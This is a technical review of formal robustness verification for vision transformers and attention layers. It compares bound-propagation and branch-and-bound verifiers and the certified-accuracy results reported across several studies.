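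### Value products, residual sum and normalisation

Each head now multiplies its attention weights by the value vectors and adds up the results. Both factors vary, as they did when multiplying queries by keys, and a standard CROWN verifier uses the same planes. This step adds another 8,192 products in the example network.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi do not use these planes. They take a linear lower bound on the margin from the later part of the network and use it to calculate how much each value vector would contribute if it received all the attention. The coefficient $c_j$ is the smallest such contribution over the allowed images. Because softmax weights are never negative, replacing each contribution with its lower limit cannot increase the total, so the lower bound stays valid. They then apply Vertex-Softmax to each row of weights.

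With 16 rows, four heads and nine rival classes, there are 576 small problems per image. For the MNIST version of the example network at an epsilon of 0.02, solving them took an estimated 0.0002 seconds of the 1.13 seconds spent on an image. Computing the score intervals and coefficients took most of the rest, and direct CROWN took 0.11 seconds.

The method minimises each row separately, and the token's own contribution separately from the rows, so the worst cases may belong to different images, which can loosen the bound. CROWN keeps these parts connected through the pixels but handles softmax less precisely, so neither method always gives the tighter bound. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both bounds for each rival class and keep the higher one, which is valid because both are.

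The residual sum, in which the network adds the attention output to the token's previous value, is linear, so CROWN and zonotopes treat it exactly. IBP does not, because it ignores the dependence of the attention output on that value. If a coordinate $t$ ranges from −1 to 1 and attention returns $-0.5t$, the sum ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, but IBP returns −1.5 to 1.5.

Attention also complicates the backward pass, since every output token depends on every input token. Shi and colleagues (2020) therefore carried linear bounds forwards through attention and backwards through the rest of the network. On small Yelp classifiers, with one word of the input altered, a fully backward method certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.136 in 144 seconds. The mixed method reached the same radius in 26 seconds. A fully forward method took 13 seconds but certified only 0.084.

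Forward bounds are looser because the gap between the lower and upper functions grows with the absolute values of the weights at each layer, whereas positive and negative weights can cancel in a backward pass. The mixed method also saves less time when more tokens change, because its forward bounds are functions of the altered words alone. Under the whole-image model, every patch of an image is altered.

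Normalisation can loosen the bounds more than any of these steps. The standard version subtracts the average of a token's coordinates, which is a linear step, then divides by their standard deviation, which is nonlinear. To bound the standard deviation, the verifier must bound the square of each coordinate's difference from the average. If that difference could be positive or negative, the best linear lower bound in use for its square is 0. When this happens to many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation comes close to zero, and dividing by it makes the output range very wide.

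Shi and colleagues (2020) removed the division from layer normalization but kept the subtraction of the mean. For one-layer Yelp classifiers, accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.5%, and the average certified ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.005 to 0.043. The radii alone are a little misleading, because the change also made the network easier to fool. The distance to the nearest word that changed the answer fell from 3.07 to 0.155. As a share of that distance, the certified radius rose from about 0.2% to 27%, so the bounds became far tighter.

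The ViTs that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi study have no normalisation. Shi and colleagues (2024) list squares and square roots among the nonlinear operations in their ViTs, so their verifier has to bound the standard deviation used in normalisation.

### The MLP and the margin

The nonlinear function in the MLP is usually ReLU in the networks that researchers verify. If the input $h$ of a ReLU unit is always positive or always negative, the unit is linear and costs nothing. If $h$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the verifier uses

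$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Plain CROWN sets the lower slope $\alpha$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Alpha-CROWN instead adjusts the slope to raise the final margin, even if that leaves a larger area.

Suppose the margin is $1 + z_1 - z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the outputs of two ReLU units with the same input $h$, which ranges from −1 to 3. The outputs always cancel, so the true margin is 1. IBP allows each output to be anywhere from 0 to 3 and returns 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. CROWN replaces $z_1$ with its lower line $h$ and $z_2$ with its upper line $0.75h + 0.75$:

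$$1 + h - (0.75h + 0.75) = 0.25 + 0.25h$$

This bound falls to 0 when $h$ is −1, and a certificate needs a positive bound. With a slope of 0.75 for the lower line, the terms in $h$ cancel and the bound is 0.25, which certifies the image. The slope of 1 gives the worse margin even though its relaxation is locally tighter, with an area of 2 between the two lines compared with 3 for the slope of 0.75.

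A zonotope can also reach 0.25 here. It encloses each unit between two parallel lines of slope 0.75 and gives each unit's error its own symbol. The dependence on $h$ cancels, but the errors don't, even though they are identical.

After the last layer, the verifier directly bounds the margin, which is the difference between the correct class's score and another class's score. If it bounded the scores separately and found that the correct class scores between 2 and 5 and the other between 1 and 4, the overlapping ranges wouldn't prove that the correct class always scores higher, even though the difference may be exactly 1 for every image. Because the classifier is linear, CROWN can subtract the other class's weights from the correct class's before the backward pass begins, which cancels whatever the two scores have in common.

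### Splitting when the bound falls short

If the margin bound is still negative, the verifier can split a nonlinear function's input range in two and bound each half separately. This gives tighter results because the function is closer to a straight line over a shorter range. Most earlier work on this method, called branch and bound, dealt with ReLU networks, where the only sensible place to split is zero. Shi and colleagues (2024) generalised it to any nonlinear operation with an algorithm called GenBaB.

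GenBaB begins with an ordinary bound computation and stops if that certifies the image. Otherwise it keeps a list of unsolved cases, starting with the original problem. It repeatedly takes a case from the list, picks a neuron whose value lies between $l$ and $u$, and splits the case at a point $p$. The neuron lies between $l$ and $p$ in one new case and between $p$ and $u$ in the other. The algorithm computes a new margin bound for each, drops those with a positive bound and adds the rest to the list. The image is certified when the list is empty. In practice a GPU handles many cases at once.

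Each case also covers only the images that put the neuron in the chosen half. GenBaB includes this condition in the bound through adjustable weights called Lagrange multipliers. In the margin example, splitting both ReLU units at zero makes every case linear, and with these conditions the bound rises from 0.25 to the true value of 1.

Splitting one neuron's range can tighten the bounds on several operations at once. In the example network, each query coordinate enters 16 products, one for each key, so narrowing its range tightens the planes for all 16. GenBaB therefore chooses which neuron to split, rather than which operation, and adds up the effects on every operation that the neuron feeds.

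To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the result of splitting each candidate, because a full bound computation for every one would take too long. The initial computation has already stored linear bounds on each candidate neuron in terms of the pixels. To score a candidate, GenBaB recomputes the relaxations just after that neuron, propagates the margin bound back to the neuron, and then substitutes the stored bounds to express the margin bound directly in terms of the pixels. The result approximates the margin bound after the split. An older method for ReLU networks stopped just before the neuron and discarded the remaining linear terms, which made its estimates less accurate.

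When GenBaB splits the input interval of a nonlinear function, it looks for the point that leaves the smallest total gap between the lower and upper linear bounds, summed over both parts. This isn't always the midpoint. For example, if the exponential between −1 and 1 is bounded above by the straight line between its end points and below by the tangent at the midpoint, the area between the bounds is 1.09. Splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 0.29, and splitting at about 0.16, where the curve is steeper, reduces it to 0.27.

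To save time during verification, GenBaB finds the best split points beforehand. It goes through a grid of possible ranges and saves the best split point for each in a lookup table. During verification, it looks up the nearest range and uses the midpoint if that entry doesn't give a valid point. The table also covers products, for which GenBaB measures the gap between the bounds as a volume. Building the table for a ViT took 746 seconds, but GenBaB only has to do this once per network.

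Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how much each choice contributed on fully connected CIFAR-10 networks at an epsilon of 1/255, with the same training and the same filtering of cases as for their ViTs. For a network of four layers of 100 neurons with sine activations, branch and bound with the older scoring method and midpoint splits verified 9 of 100 cases. The new scoring method raised this to 56, and adding the lookup table raised it to 60. With GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the three counts were 64, 74 and 82. On a wider GeLU network, with 500 neurons per layer, they were 39, 36 and 39, so the two additions together gave no improvement.

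## How much can be certified when the network has a single attention layer?

For networks with a single attention layer, the best verifiers have certified from about 1% to 97% of the images tested, depending on the network, the number of classes and epsilon. Most of the evidence comes from two groups of networks. Wei and colleagues trained three MNIST classifiers with two or four tokens, and Shi and colleagues (2024) later verified them with GenBaB. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained networks whose tokens come from image patches, and some of these networks have an MLP after the attention layer.

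### Three networks with two or four tokens

In these networks, a fully connected first layer produces the tokens. Wei and colleagues trained all three on images attacked with PGD. The networks differ in width:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the first layer | 16 | 144 | 256 |
| Tokens | 2 of length 8 | 4 of length 36 | 4 of length 64 |
| Attention heads | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Attention scores | 8 | 48 | 64 |
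| Products of two varying quantities | 64 | 1,152 | 2,048 |
| Parameters (approximate) | 13,000 | 120,000 | 220,000 |
| Test accuracy | 90.25% | 97.41% | 98.28% |

The products come from multiplying queries by keys and attention weights by values. The example network with 16 patches has 16,384 of them, so even the large network here has a much smaller attention layer than the example. More than 90% of the large network's parameters are in its first layer.

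Wei and colleagues tested their softmax bounds inside CROWN, which accepts only linear functions. They therefore replaced each curved bound with its tangent plane at the midpoint of the score ranges. A plane that touches a convex lower bound from below is also a valid lower bound, so the proofs remain sound. They compared these planes with the older linear bounds, which treat each step of softmax separately.

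At an epsilon of 0.02, the verifiers proved the following numbers of cases out of 500 test images:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN with the older linear softmax bounds | 339 (67.8%) | 150 (30.0%) | 65 (13.0%) |
| CROWN with the best tangent planes of Wei and colleagues | 406 (81.2%) | 358 (71.6%) | 206 (41.2%) |
| alpha-CROWN, no branching | 444 (88.8%) | 388 (77.6%) | 176 (35.2%) |
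| GenBaB | 450 (90.0%) | 455 (91.0%) | 232 (46.4%) |
| Attack upper bound | 463 (92.6%) | 479 (95.8%) | 482 (96.4%) |

GenBaB comes close to the attack upper bound on the small and medium networks, leaving only 13 and 24 images undecided, but it leaves 250 undecided on the large network. The large network is the most accurate of the three and withstands the attack on the most images, yet GenBaB certifies by far the fewest images on it. Some of those 250 images may have counterexamples that PGD missed, but loose bounds are the more likely reason for most of the gap because the attack succeeded on only 18 of the 500 images.

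The number of products alone doesn't explain the drop. The medium network has 18 times as many products as the small one, and GenBaB still proves 95% of the cases that survive the attack. The large network has less than twice as many as the medium one, but the share falls to 48%. Wei and colleagues published one trained network of each size, so the drop could come from the extra width or from the particular weights that training produced. Training several networks of each size would help separate the two.

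The figures for the small network are inconsistent. Wei and colleagues report accuracies of 89.2%, 98.2% and 99% for the three networks, which would be 446, 491 and 495 correct answers out of 500. A misclassified image cannot be certified, so no verifier should prove more than 446 cases for the small network, but GenBaB proved 450 (90.0%), and 463 survived the attack. Shi and colleagues may have used a different set of 500 images, or they may have tested whether the network keeps its own prediction, right or wrong. Until this is resolved, it is safer to read the 90.0% as a share of verified instances than as certified accuracy. The figures for the other two networks do not have this problem.

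### Better softmax bounds and branching

Wei and colleagues also repeated the test at epsilons of 0.016 and 0.024, about one pixel step (1/255) below and above 0.02. As epsilon rose, the share certified with their best bounds fell from 84.0% to 81.2% to 76.4% for the small network, and from 70.8% to 41.2% to 11.6% for the large one. A single certified rate for the large network is therefore a poor measure of its general robustness, because changing epsilon by one pixel step moves the rate by about 30 percentage points.

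The softmax bounds matter more on the larger networks. At 0.02, the best tangent planes certify 1.2 times as many images as the older bounds on the small network, 2.4 times as many on the medium one and 3.2 times as many on the large one. On the large network they certify 206 images, compared with 176 for alpha-CROWN without branching, even though alpha-CROWN tunes its relaxations for each image. Breaking softmax into loosely bounded steps can apparently loosen the final bounds more than tuning the slopes afterwards tightens them.

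Branching recovers much of this loss, adding 6 proofs on the small network, 67 on the medium one and 56 on the large one. The published totals don't show whether GenBaB's 232 proofs on the large network include all 206 earlier ones, so running both verifiers might certify more than 232 images.

Wei and colleagues left tighter bounds on the inner products in attention to later work. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, introduced two families of adjustable linear bounds for these products.

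A different kind of test removes the doubt about undecided cases. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed classifiers with one head of softmax attention that are robust by design. They first worked out how far a permitted change can move the attention output and how strongly the class scores can respond. They then gave the correct class a starting margin too large for that movement to cancel:

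$$\mu(X_0) > 2 L_h \sqrt{n}\, L_{\text{attn}}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\mu(X_0)$ is the margin on the original input and $n$ is the number of tokens. $L_{\text{attn}}$ limits how fast the attention output can change, and $L_h$ limits how fast each class score can change in response.

Three of the five verifiers tested could run these networks, and each proved all 17 cases. alpha,beta-CROWN, which now includes GenBaB, took 138 seconds on average, and PyRAT took 6. Softmax attention therefore does not in itself prevent certification when the margin is large. But a case that can be proved with such a simple inequality has a large margin, and the undecided images on the large MNIST network may have very small ones.

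### Patches as tokens, without an MLP

On their simpler networks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared CROWN with Vertex-CROWN, their verifier based on Vertex-Softmax.

The rates below count only correctly classified images. Each training run used a different random seed, and the results are averages over the runs.

| Classes | Tokens | Epsilon | Clean accuracy | Runs and images per run | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
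|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 99.2% | 3 × 1,000 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 99.2% | 3 × 1,000 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 99.2% | 3 × 1,000 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 99.3% | 2 × 500 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 99.3% | 2 × 500 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 87.5% | 3 × 500 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 87.5% | 3 × 500 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

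The gain is largest at an epsilon of 0.03 on zeros and ones, where Vertex-CROWN certifies most of the images that CROWN leaves undecided, because its average margin bound is still positive there and CROWN's is not. With 16 tokens, CROWN's average bound falls from 1.9 at an epsilon of 0.02 to −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05, while Vertex-CROWN's falls from 4.6 to 2.4 to −2.1. Some of CROWN's bounds become very loose as the score ranges widen, but the exact softmax bound is a weighted average of its coefficients, so it always stays within their range.

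The networks with 49 tokens have higher rates than those with 16, under both verifiers. Their smaller patches may be part of the reason. Each patch has 16 pixels instead of 49, so if the weights are the same size, the worst pattern moves a token coordinate only about a third as far. The networks also differ in their trained weights, and the figures for 49 tokens come from only two training runs. The gain from Vertex-CROWN at 0.03 was 32.6 percentage points in one run and 59.4 in the other, so the average of 46 is a rough guide to what a third run would give.

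With all ten digits, Vertex-CROWN roughly quadruples CROWN's rate at 0.02 but certifies only about one in eight correctly classified images. Multiplying that fraction by the clean accuracy gives a certified accuracy of about 11%. Zeros and ones look very different, and a proof that separates them needs only one positive margin, while a ten-class proof needs nine. If each of the nine margins were provable for 80% of images, independently of the others, all nine would be provable for only 13%. Real margins are not independent, but the calculation shows how a verifier can do fairly well on each pair of classes and still certify few images.

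The ten-digit networks may also lack robustness. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention no adversarial or certified training, and they report no attack upper bound for their image networks. An image that neither verifier certifies might have a counterexample that an ordinary attack would find in seconds. The 12.9% and the 46.4% on the large network of Wei and colleagues therefore cannot be used to compare the verifiers, although both results are for MNIST at 0.02. The networks were also trained differently, and the percentages have different denominators.

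### Full blocks with an MLP

For networks with an MLP, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used their hybrid verifier, which keeps the higher of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds. They trained five networks for each setting and tested each network on the first 100 evaluation images, for a total of 500 cases per setting. The CROWN and Hybrid columns give certified accuracies. The last column gives the share of correctly classified cases that the hybrid certified.

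| Dataset | Token length, heads | Epsilon | Clean accuracy | CROWN | Hybrid | Hybrid, share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 32, 4 | 0.01 | 70.8% | 45.6% | 48.4% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32, 4 | 0.02 | 70.8% | 5.6% | 14.0% | 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32, 4 | 0.03 | 70.8% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16, 2 | 0.02 | 67.2% | 9.6% | 25.2% | 37% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 32, 4 | 0.005 | 34.6% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 40% |
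| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 32, 4 | 0.01 | 34.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7% |

The exact softmax bound helps little when epsilon is small. On Fashion-MNIST at an epsilon of 0.01, it beat CROWN's bound on only 31% of the correctly classified images, and for more than half of them the hybrid bound was no better than CROWN's. At 0.02, it was better on 99.7% of them. Vertex-CROWN alone certified 70 of the 500 cases at that epsilon, as many as the hybrid, so CROWN's 28 proofs added no further cases. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid likewise improved the bound on 28% of correctly classified images at 0.005 and on all of them at 0.01.

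A smaller network is again easier to certify. Halving the token length and the number of heads lowers clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 3.6 points but raises the hybrid's certified accuracy at 0.02 from 14.0% to 25.2%. This comparison uses five training runs at each size, so it is better supported than the drop on the large network of Wei and colleagues.

For MNIST, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained three networks of the larger kind and tested 200 correctly classified images on each. At a perturbation radius of 0.02, the certified rate was 10.2% with CROWN and 14.3% with the hybrid. Clean accuracy averaged 74.9%, so the hybrid's rate corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 11% over all images.

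These clean accuracies are very low. An MNIST network that gets a quarter of the digits wrong performs far below what the architecture can achieve. The small network of Wei and colleagues reaches 90% on MNIST with only about 13,000 parameters, even though it was trained adversarially, which usually lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi present their network as a deliberately difficult test.

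The networks classified only 188 of the 500 CIFAR-10 cases correctly, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 37.6%. This low accuracy also makes the certification rates hard to apply to better networks. A well-trained network might have larger margins, which would make proofs easier, or larger weights, which would loosen the bounds. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger. They do support a comparison of CROWN and the hybrid on these networks, since both verifiers were tested on the same networks and images.

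The small number of training runs limits even that conclusion. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi resampled the runs to see how much the gains vary. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.02, the gain was 8.4 points (interval 5.8 to 11.2) for the larger network and 15.6 points (14.2 to 16.6) for the smaller one. On CIFAR-10 at 0.01, it was 2.2 points (0.8 to 3.8). They describe the intervals as stability checks where there are only two or three runs, and five runs are still few. All the intervals lie above zero, but this is weak evidence for the hybrid, because a verifier that keeps the higher of two bounds cannot do worse than either. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its sign. The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty about the images. If the evaluation order is fixed, all five networks were tested on the same 100 images, so the 500 cases are not independent.

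### Comparisons with stronger verifiers

CROWN is a weak baseline because alpha-CROWN and branch and bound both improve on it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared Vertex-CROWN with these stronger methods on small synthetic attention blocks and on one kind of trained patch-attention network, which has several heads and a residual connection and classifies 99.8% of images correctly. They did not run the stronger methods on the full blocks with an MLP.

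| Problem | Epsilon | CROWN | alpha-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4 tokens of length 16 | 0.03 | – | 74.2% | 74.2% | – |
| Synthetic, 4 tokens of length 16 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Synthetic, 4 tokens of length 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| Synthetic, 6 tokens of length 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3% | 59.1% | – |
| Trained residual network | 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | 33.7% | – |
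| Trained residual network | 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% | – |

On the synthetic blocks, Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per problem and alpha-CROWN 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. Branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem, averaged 268 seconds in one setting and 395 in the other. On the trained network, Vertex-CROWN took 0.07 seconds and alpha-CROWN 3.7.

The two settings with branch and bound have only 24 problems each. With tokens of length 16, Vertex-CROWN solved 15 problems and alpha-CROWN solved 12. Vertex-CROWN solved four that alpha-CROWN missed, and alpha-CROWN solved one that Vertex-CROWN missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 38% of the time. With tokens of length 32, Vertex-CROWN solved six problems that alpha-CROWN missed and missed none that alpha-CROWN solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance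 only about 3% of the time, so the advantage is more convincing in this setting.

Branch and bound did surprisingly poorly, given that branching added 67 proofs on the medium network of Wei and colleagues. It solved 12 of the 24 problems in one setting and 7 in the other, at most one more than alpha-CROWN, which needs less than two seconds. In each setting, two of the 24 runs ended in an error, and most of the other failures ended without a decision. Shi and colleagues found that the choice of neuron and split point can change the number of proofs severalfold, so the result may depend on how the verifier was configured for these blocks and is not good evidence that branching cannot help with softmax attention.

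On the trained network, the better method depends on epsilon. At 0.03, alpha-CROWN certifies more images and has a higher average margin bound (−0.5 compared with −2.6). At 0.05, Vertex-CROWN does better on both measures. Alpha-CROWN can tune every relaxation in the network together, which helps when the ranges are moderate. Vertex-CROWN's exact softmax bound helps more when the ranges are so wide that no linear function approximates softmax well.

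The hybrid's large speed advantage applies only to these small problems. On the full MNIST blocks, it takes about ten times as long as CROWN. Without running alpha-CROWN on those blocks, we can't tell whether the hybrid would still be faster or stronger than alpha-CROWN there.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested different numbers of tokens, using 600 random synthetic problems per setting and an epsilon of 0.02. They compared their exact solution with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues and with their reimplementation of GaLileo, an earlier verifier that uses linear softmax bounds and has no public code.

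| Tokens | GaLileo-style bounds | Log-sum-exp bounds | Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.5% | 12.8% | 18.0% |
| 8 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 32 to 128 | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The exact method performs best throughout, but its certified rate on the random problems falls to zero at 32 tokens. These problems become harder as tokens are added. The smallest margin that the attacks could find averaged 0.25 with 4 tokens but only 0.01 with 128, where even a perfect verifier would have had little positive margin to prove. Training gives the MNIST networks much larger margins, so their certified rates can be high even with 49 tokens. Those rates are the better guide to what happens on images.

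Ataei's conic method bounded each individual attention head of GPT-2 more tightly than both CROWN and alpha-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

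## How much can be certified in complete vision transformers?

On four small CIFAR-10 ViTs, the strongest verifier tested so far proved 242 of 300 hard cases at an epsilon of 1/255. The share of all test images it could certify is unknown, because the researchers first removed the easy and hopeless cases and did not publish how many they removed. Results for a larger ViT, which reads words in photographs, are easier to interpret. Its verifier certified an average of 55% of the images the network read correctly at an epsilon of 0.005.

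Both studies go beyond the single blocks studied by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi. The text-reading model has five layers, and the CIFAR-10 networks have one or two, apparently with full normalisation.

### Four CIFAR-10 networks

Shi and colleagues (2024) trained four ViTs, one for each combination of one or two layers and three or six attention heads. They trained on images attacked with seven steps of PGD, using an epsilon of 1/255 for both training and verification. They allowed each verification attempt up to 300 seconds on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

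They compared GenBaB with two verifiers that do no branching: DeepT, the zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, and alpha-CROWN, which is alpha,beta-CROWN with branching switched off. The percentages below are shares of the attack upper bound, which here equals the number of cases in each set.

| | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
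| DeepT | 0 | 1 (1.1%) | 0 | 1 (1.4%) |
| alpha,beta-CROWN without branching | 1 (1.5%) | 3 (3.3%) | 11 (15.3%) | 7 (10.1%) |
| GenBaB | 49 (73.1%) | 72 (78.3%) | 65 (90.3%) | 56 (81.2%) |
| Attack upper bound | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |
| Left undecided by GenBaB | 18 | 20 | 7 | 13 |

Branching raises the total number of proofs from 22 to 242, and most of the gain remains when the verifier splits only ReLU units. Branching helps other architectures much less. Shi and colleagues also trained two LSTMs, recurrent networks that here read each CIFAR-10 image as a sequence of four patches. With the same epsilon and filtering, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 16 to 20 on one LSTM and from 9 to 14 on the other, out of 100 cases each.

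Bonaert and colleagues had used DeepT to certify text classifiers on long sentences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. On the ViTs, DeepT was tried only on cases that CROWN had already failed to prove, so its two proofs show that it adds almost nothing to CROWN on these networks. It may still be able to prove many of the images that were left out because CROWN had already proved them.

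### From verified instances to certified accuracy

The paper does not report how many images CROWN proved robust or how many were in the original pool, so readers cannot convert the smallest network's 73.1% into a certified accuracy.

It does contain enough to narrow the question. The researchers planned to keep at most 100 cases per network, and none of the four sets reached that limit, so each set contains every hard case in its pool. The images that GenBaB left undecided are then the only ones that survived the attack without a proof:

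$$\text{accuracy under attack} - \text{certified accuracy} = \frac{\text{undecided cases}}{\text{images in the pool}}$$

For the network with one layer and six heads, 20 undecided cases would mean a gap of 10 percentage points in a pool of 200 images, 2 points in a pool of 1,000, and 0.2 points in the whole test set of 10,000. The gap probably isn't much above 13 points. The set contains 92 correctly classified images, and if the network's clean accuracy is about 60%, as it is for two similar ViTs from the same team, the pool must have held at least about 150 images.

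This measures how close the verifier came to the attack, not how robust the networks are. A network could have a small gap and still lose most of its correct answers under attack. The paper does not report the four ViTs' clean accuracy or their accuracy under attack.

It also omits the patch size, which determines how many attention scores the verifier had to handle. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels would give a CIFAR-10 image four tokens and 16 attention scores per head in each layer. Patches of 8 by 8 would give 256 scores, and patches of 4 by 4 would give 64 tokens and 4,096 scores. The four-patch LSTMs suggest that the ViTs may also have had few tokens, so the verifier may not do as well on a network with 64 tokens.

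The squares and square roots that Shi and colleagues list for the four ViTs in the table suggest that these networks use standard layer normalisation, which other researchers usually simplify or leave out. The team used batch normalisation instead in two similar ViTs it built for the annual verification competition. At test time, batch normalisation uses stored averages, so it is a linear step that makes verification no harder.

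The two-layer networks have higher verified shares than the one-layer networks with the same number of heads, but this doesn't show that depth makes certification easier. The filter may explain the difference. If CROWN's bounds are looser on deeper networks, it will miss more images that have comfortable margins, which a stronger verifier can then prove easily. Without branching, alpha-CROWN proved 18 cases on the two-layer networks and only 4 on the others, which fits this explanation. But each combination of layers and heads has only one trained network, so chance differences in training could also be responsible.

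The experiment also covers only one epsilon. Shi and colleagues tried 2/255 and 8/255 on fully connected networks but not on the ViTs, so the results don't show how quickly GenBaB's success would decline as epsilon grows.

### Certified accuracy on complete blocks

The best available figures for certified accuracy over all test images are still those of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi for single blocks with an MLP. For example, they certify 15.0% on greyscale CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.005, slightly more than 1/255. Their blocks are simpler than the ViTs above but lack the adversarial training that makes proofs easier.

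The average margin bounds roughly indicate how far a typical image is from being certified. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.02, the hybrid raised the average bound from −7.8 to −1.4. The average is still negative, so the verifier would need to raise the bound by about another 1.4 to certify a typical image.

Better bounds on the products in attention might supply part of that. Liu and colleagues tested their bounds on ten sentiment classifiers, including the small language model TinyBERT, with 140 verification tasks for each. Alpha-CROWN already tunes the same family of planes, so their gain over it on images might be small.

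### A vision transformer that reads text

The network in STR-Cert is larger than any of these and has a harder task. Shao and colleagues trained a ViT to read a word from a greyscale image of 20 by 100 pixels. The image is split into 80 patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and each patch becomes a token of 128 numbers. The network has five layers and about 700,000 parameters. Each head computes about 6,400 attention scores per layer, 25 times as many as in the MNIST example with 16 patches.

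The network outputs a sequence of characters instead of a single class. At each position it chooses among 42 symbols, one of which marks the end of the word. A certificate has to show that no permitted change alters any symbol up to and including that marker. For a five-letter word, the verifier must prove that the chosen symbol outscores the other 41 at each of six positions. That requires 246 positive margins, compared with nine for a CIFAR-10 image.

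Two choices make this feasible. The normalisation layers subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the verifier handles them without approximation. The verifier also uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. It starts with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, finds the weight with the widest range and replaces it with one minus the sum of the others. Suppose three weights range from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8. The first two sum to between 0.3 and 0.7, so the third must also lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In the experiments, this step never reduced the number of certified images.

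Shao and colleagues used the first 200 correctly read images from each of six datasets. For comparison, they trained two text-recognition models of about 500,000 parameters that combine convolutional layers with one or two LSTM layers. They also trained ViTs with four and six layers. The figures below are averages of the six published rates.

| Network | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
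|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 4 layers | 97.1% | 72.2% | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| ViT, 5 layers | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 25.8% |
| ViT, 6 layers | 92.5% | 61.1% | 43.3% | 18.1% |
| Convolutional, 1 LSTM layer | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | – |
| Convolutional, 2 LSTM layers | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | – |

These rates cover only correctly classified images, so certified accuracy over all images is lower. Without an upper bound from attacks, it is also unclear how many of the uncertified images an attacker could break.

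The two smallest values of epsilon, 0.001 and 0.003, are below 1/255, the smallest change to a pixel that an ordinary image file can record. Certificates at those sizes are therefore of little use against an attacker who edits the file. The columns for 0.005 and 0.01 are the ones to compare with results on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

The certified rate varies widely between datasets. At 0.005, the five-layer ViT's rate is 74.5% on a set of computer-made images containing text, but only 41.0% on photographs taken with Google Glass while the wearer was moving, probably because blurred or awkwardly angled words lower the network's confidence. Among the images on which the network was most confident, the certified share was close to 100%, as expected from a method that needs a positive lower bound on every margin.

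Adding a fifth layer to the ViT lowers the certified percentage by about one point, while adding a sixth lowers it by 12 points at 0.005. If each layer loosened the bounds by a constant factor, the fifth should have caused a larger drop. The trained weights of the six-layer network may partly explain the 12-point drop, and a few more training runs at each depth would help settle whether they do.

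LSTM networks with one LSTM layer do about as well as the ViT at small epsilons but fall behind at 0.005. An LSTM processes its input one step at a time and multiplies varying quantities at each step, so errors in the bounds build up along the sequence. The certified rates for both LSTM networks drop sharply for words of more than nine characters. The ViT predicts all the characters in parallel, so a longer word adds margins to prove without adding depth, and its certified rate falls less. Verifying the ViT takes 14 seconds per image, compared with 49 and 92 for the LSTM networks.

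These results look much better than alpha-CROWN's on the CIFAR-10 ViTs, where it proved 7% of cases without branching, but much of the difference comes from filtering. Shi and colleagues threw out easy cases of a kind that STR-Cert's test sets still contain. STR-Cert itself builds on DeepPoly, which Shao and colleagues describe as equivalent to CROWN.

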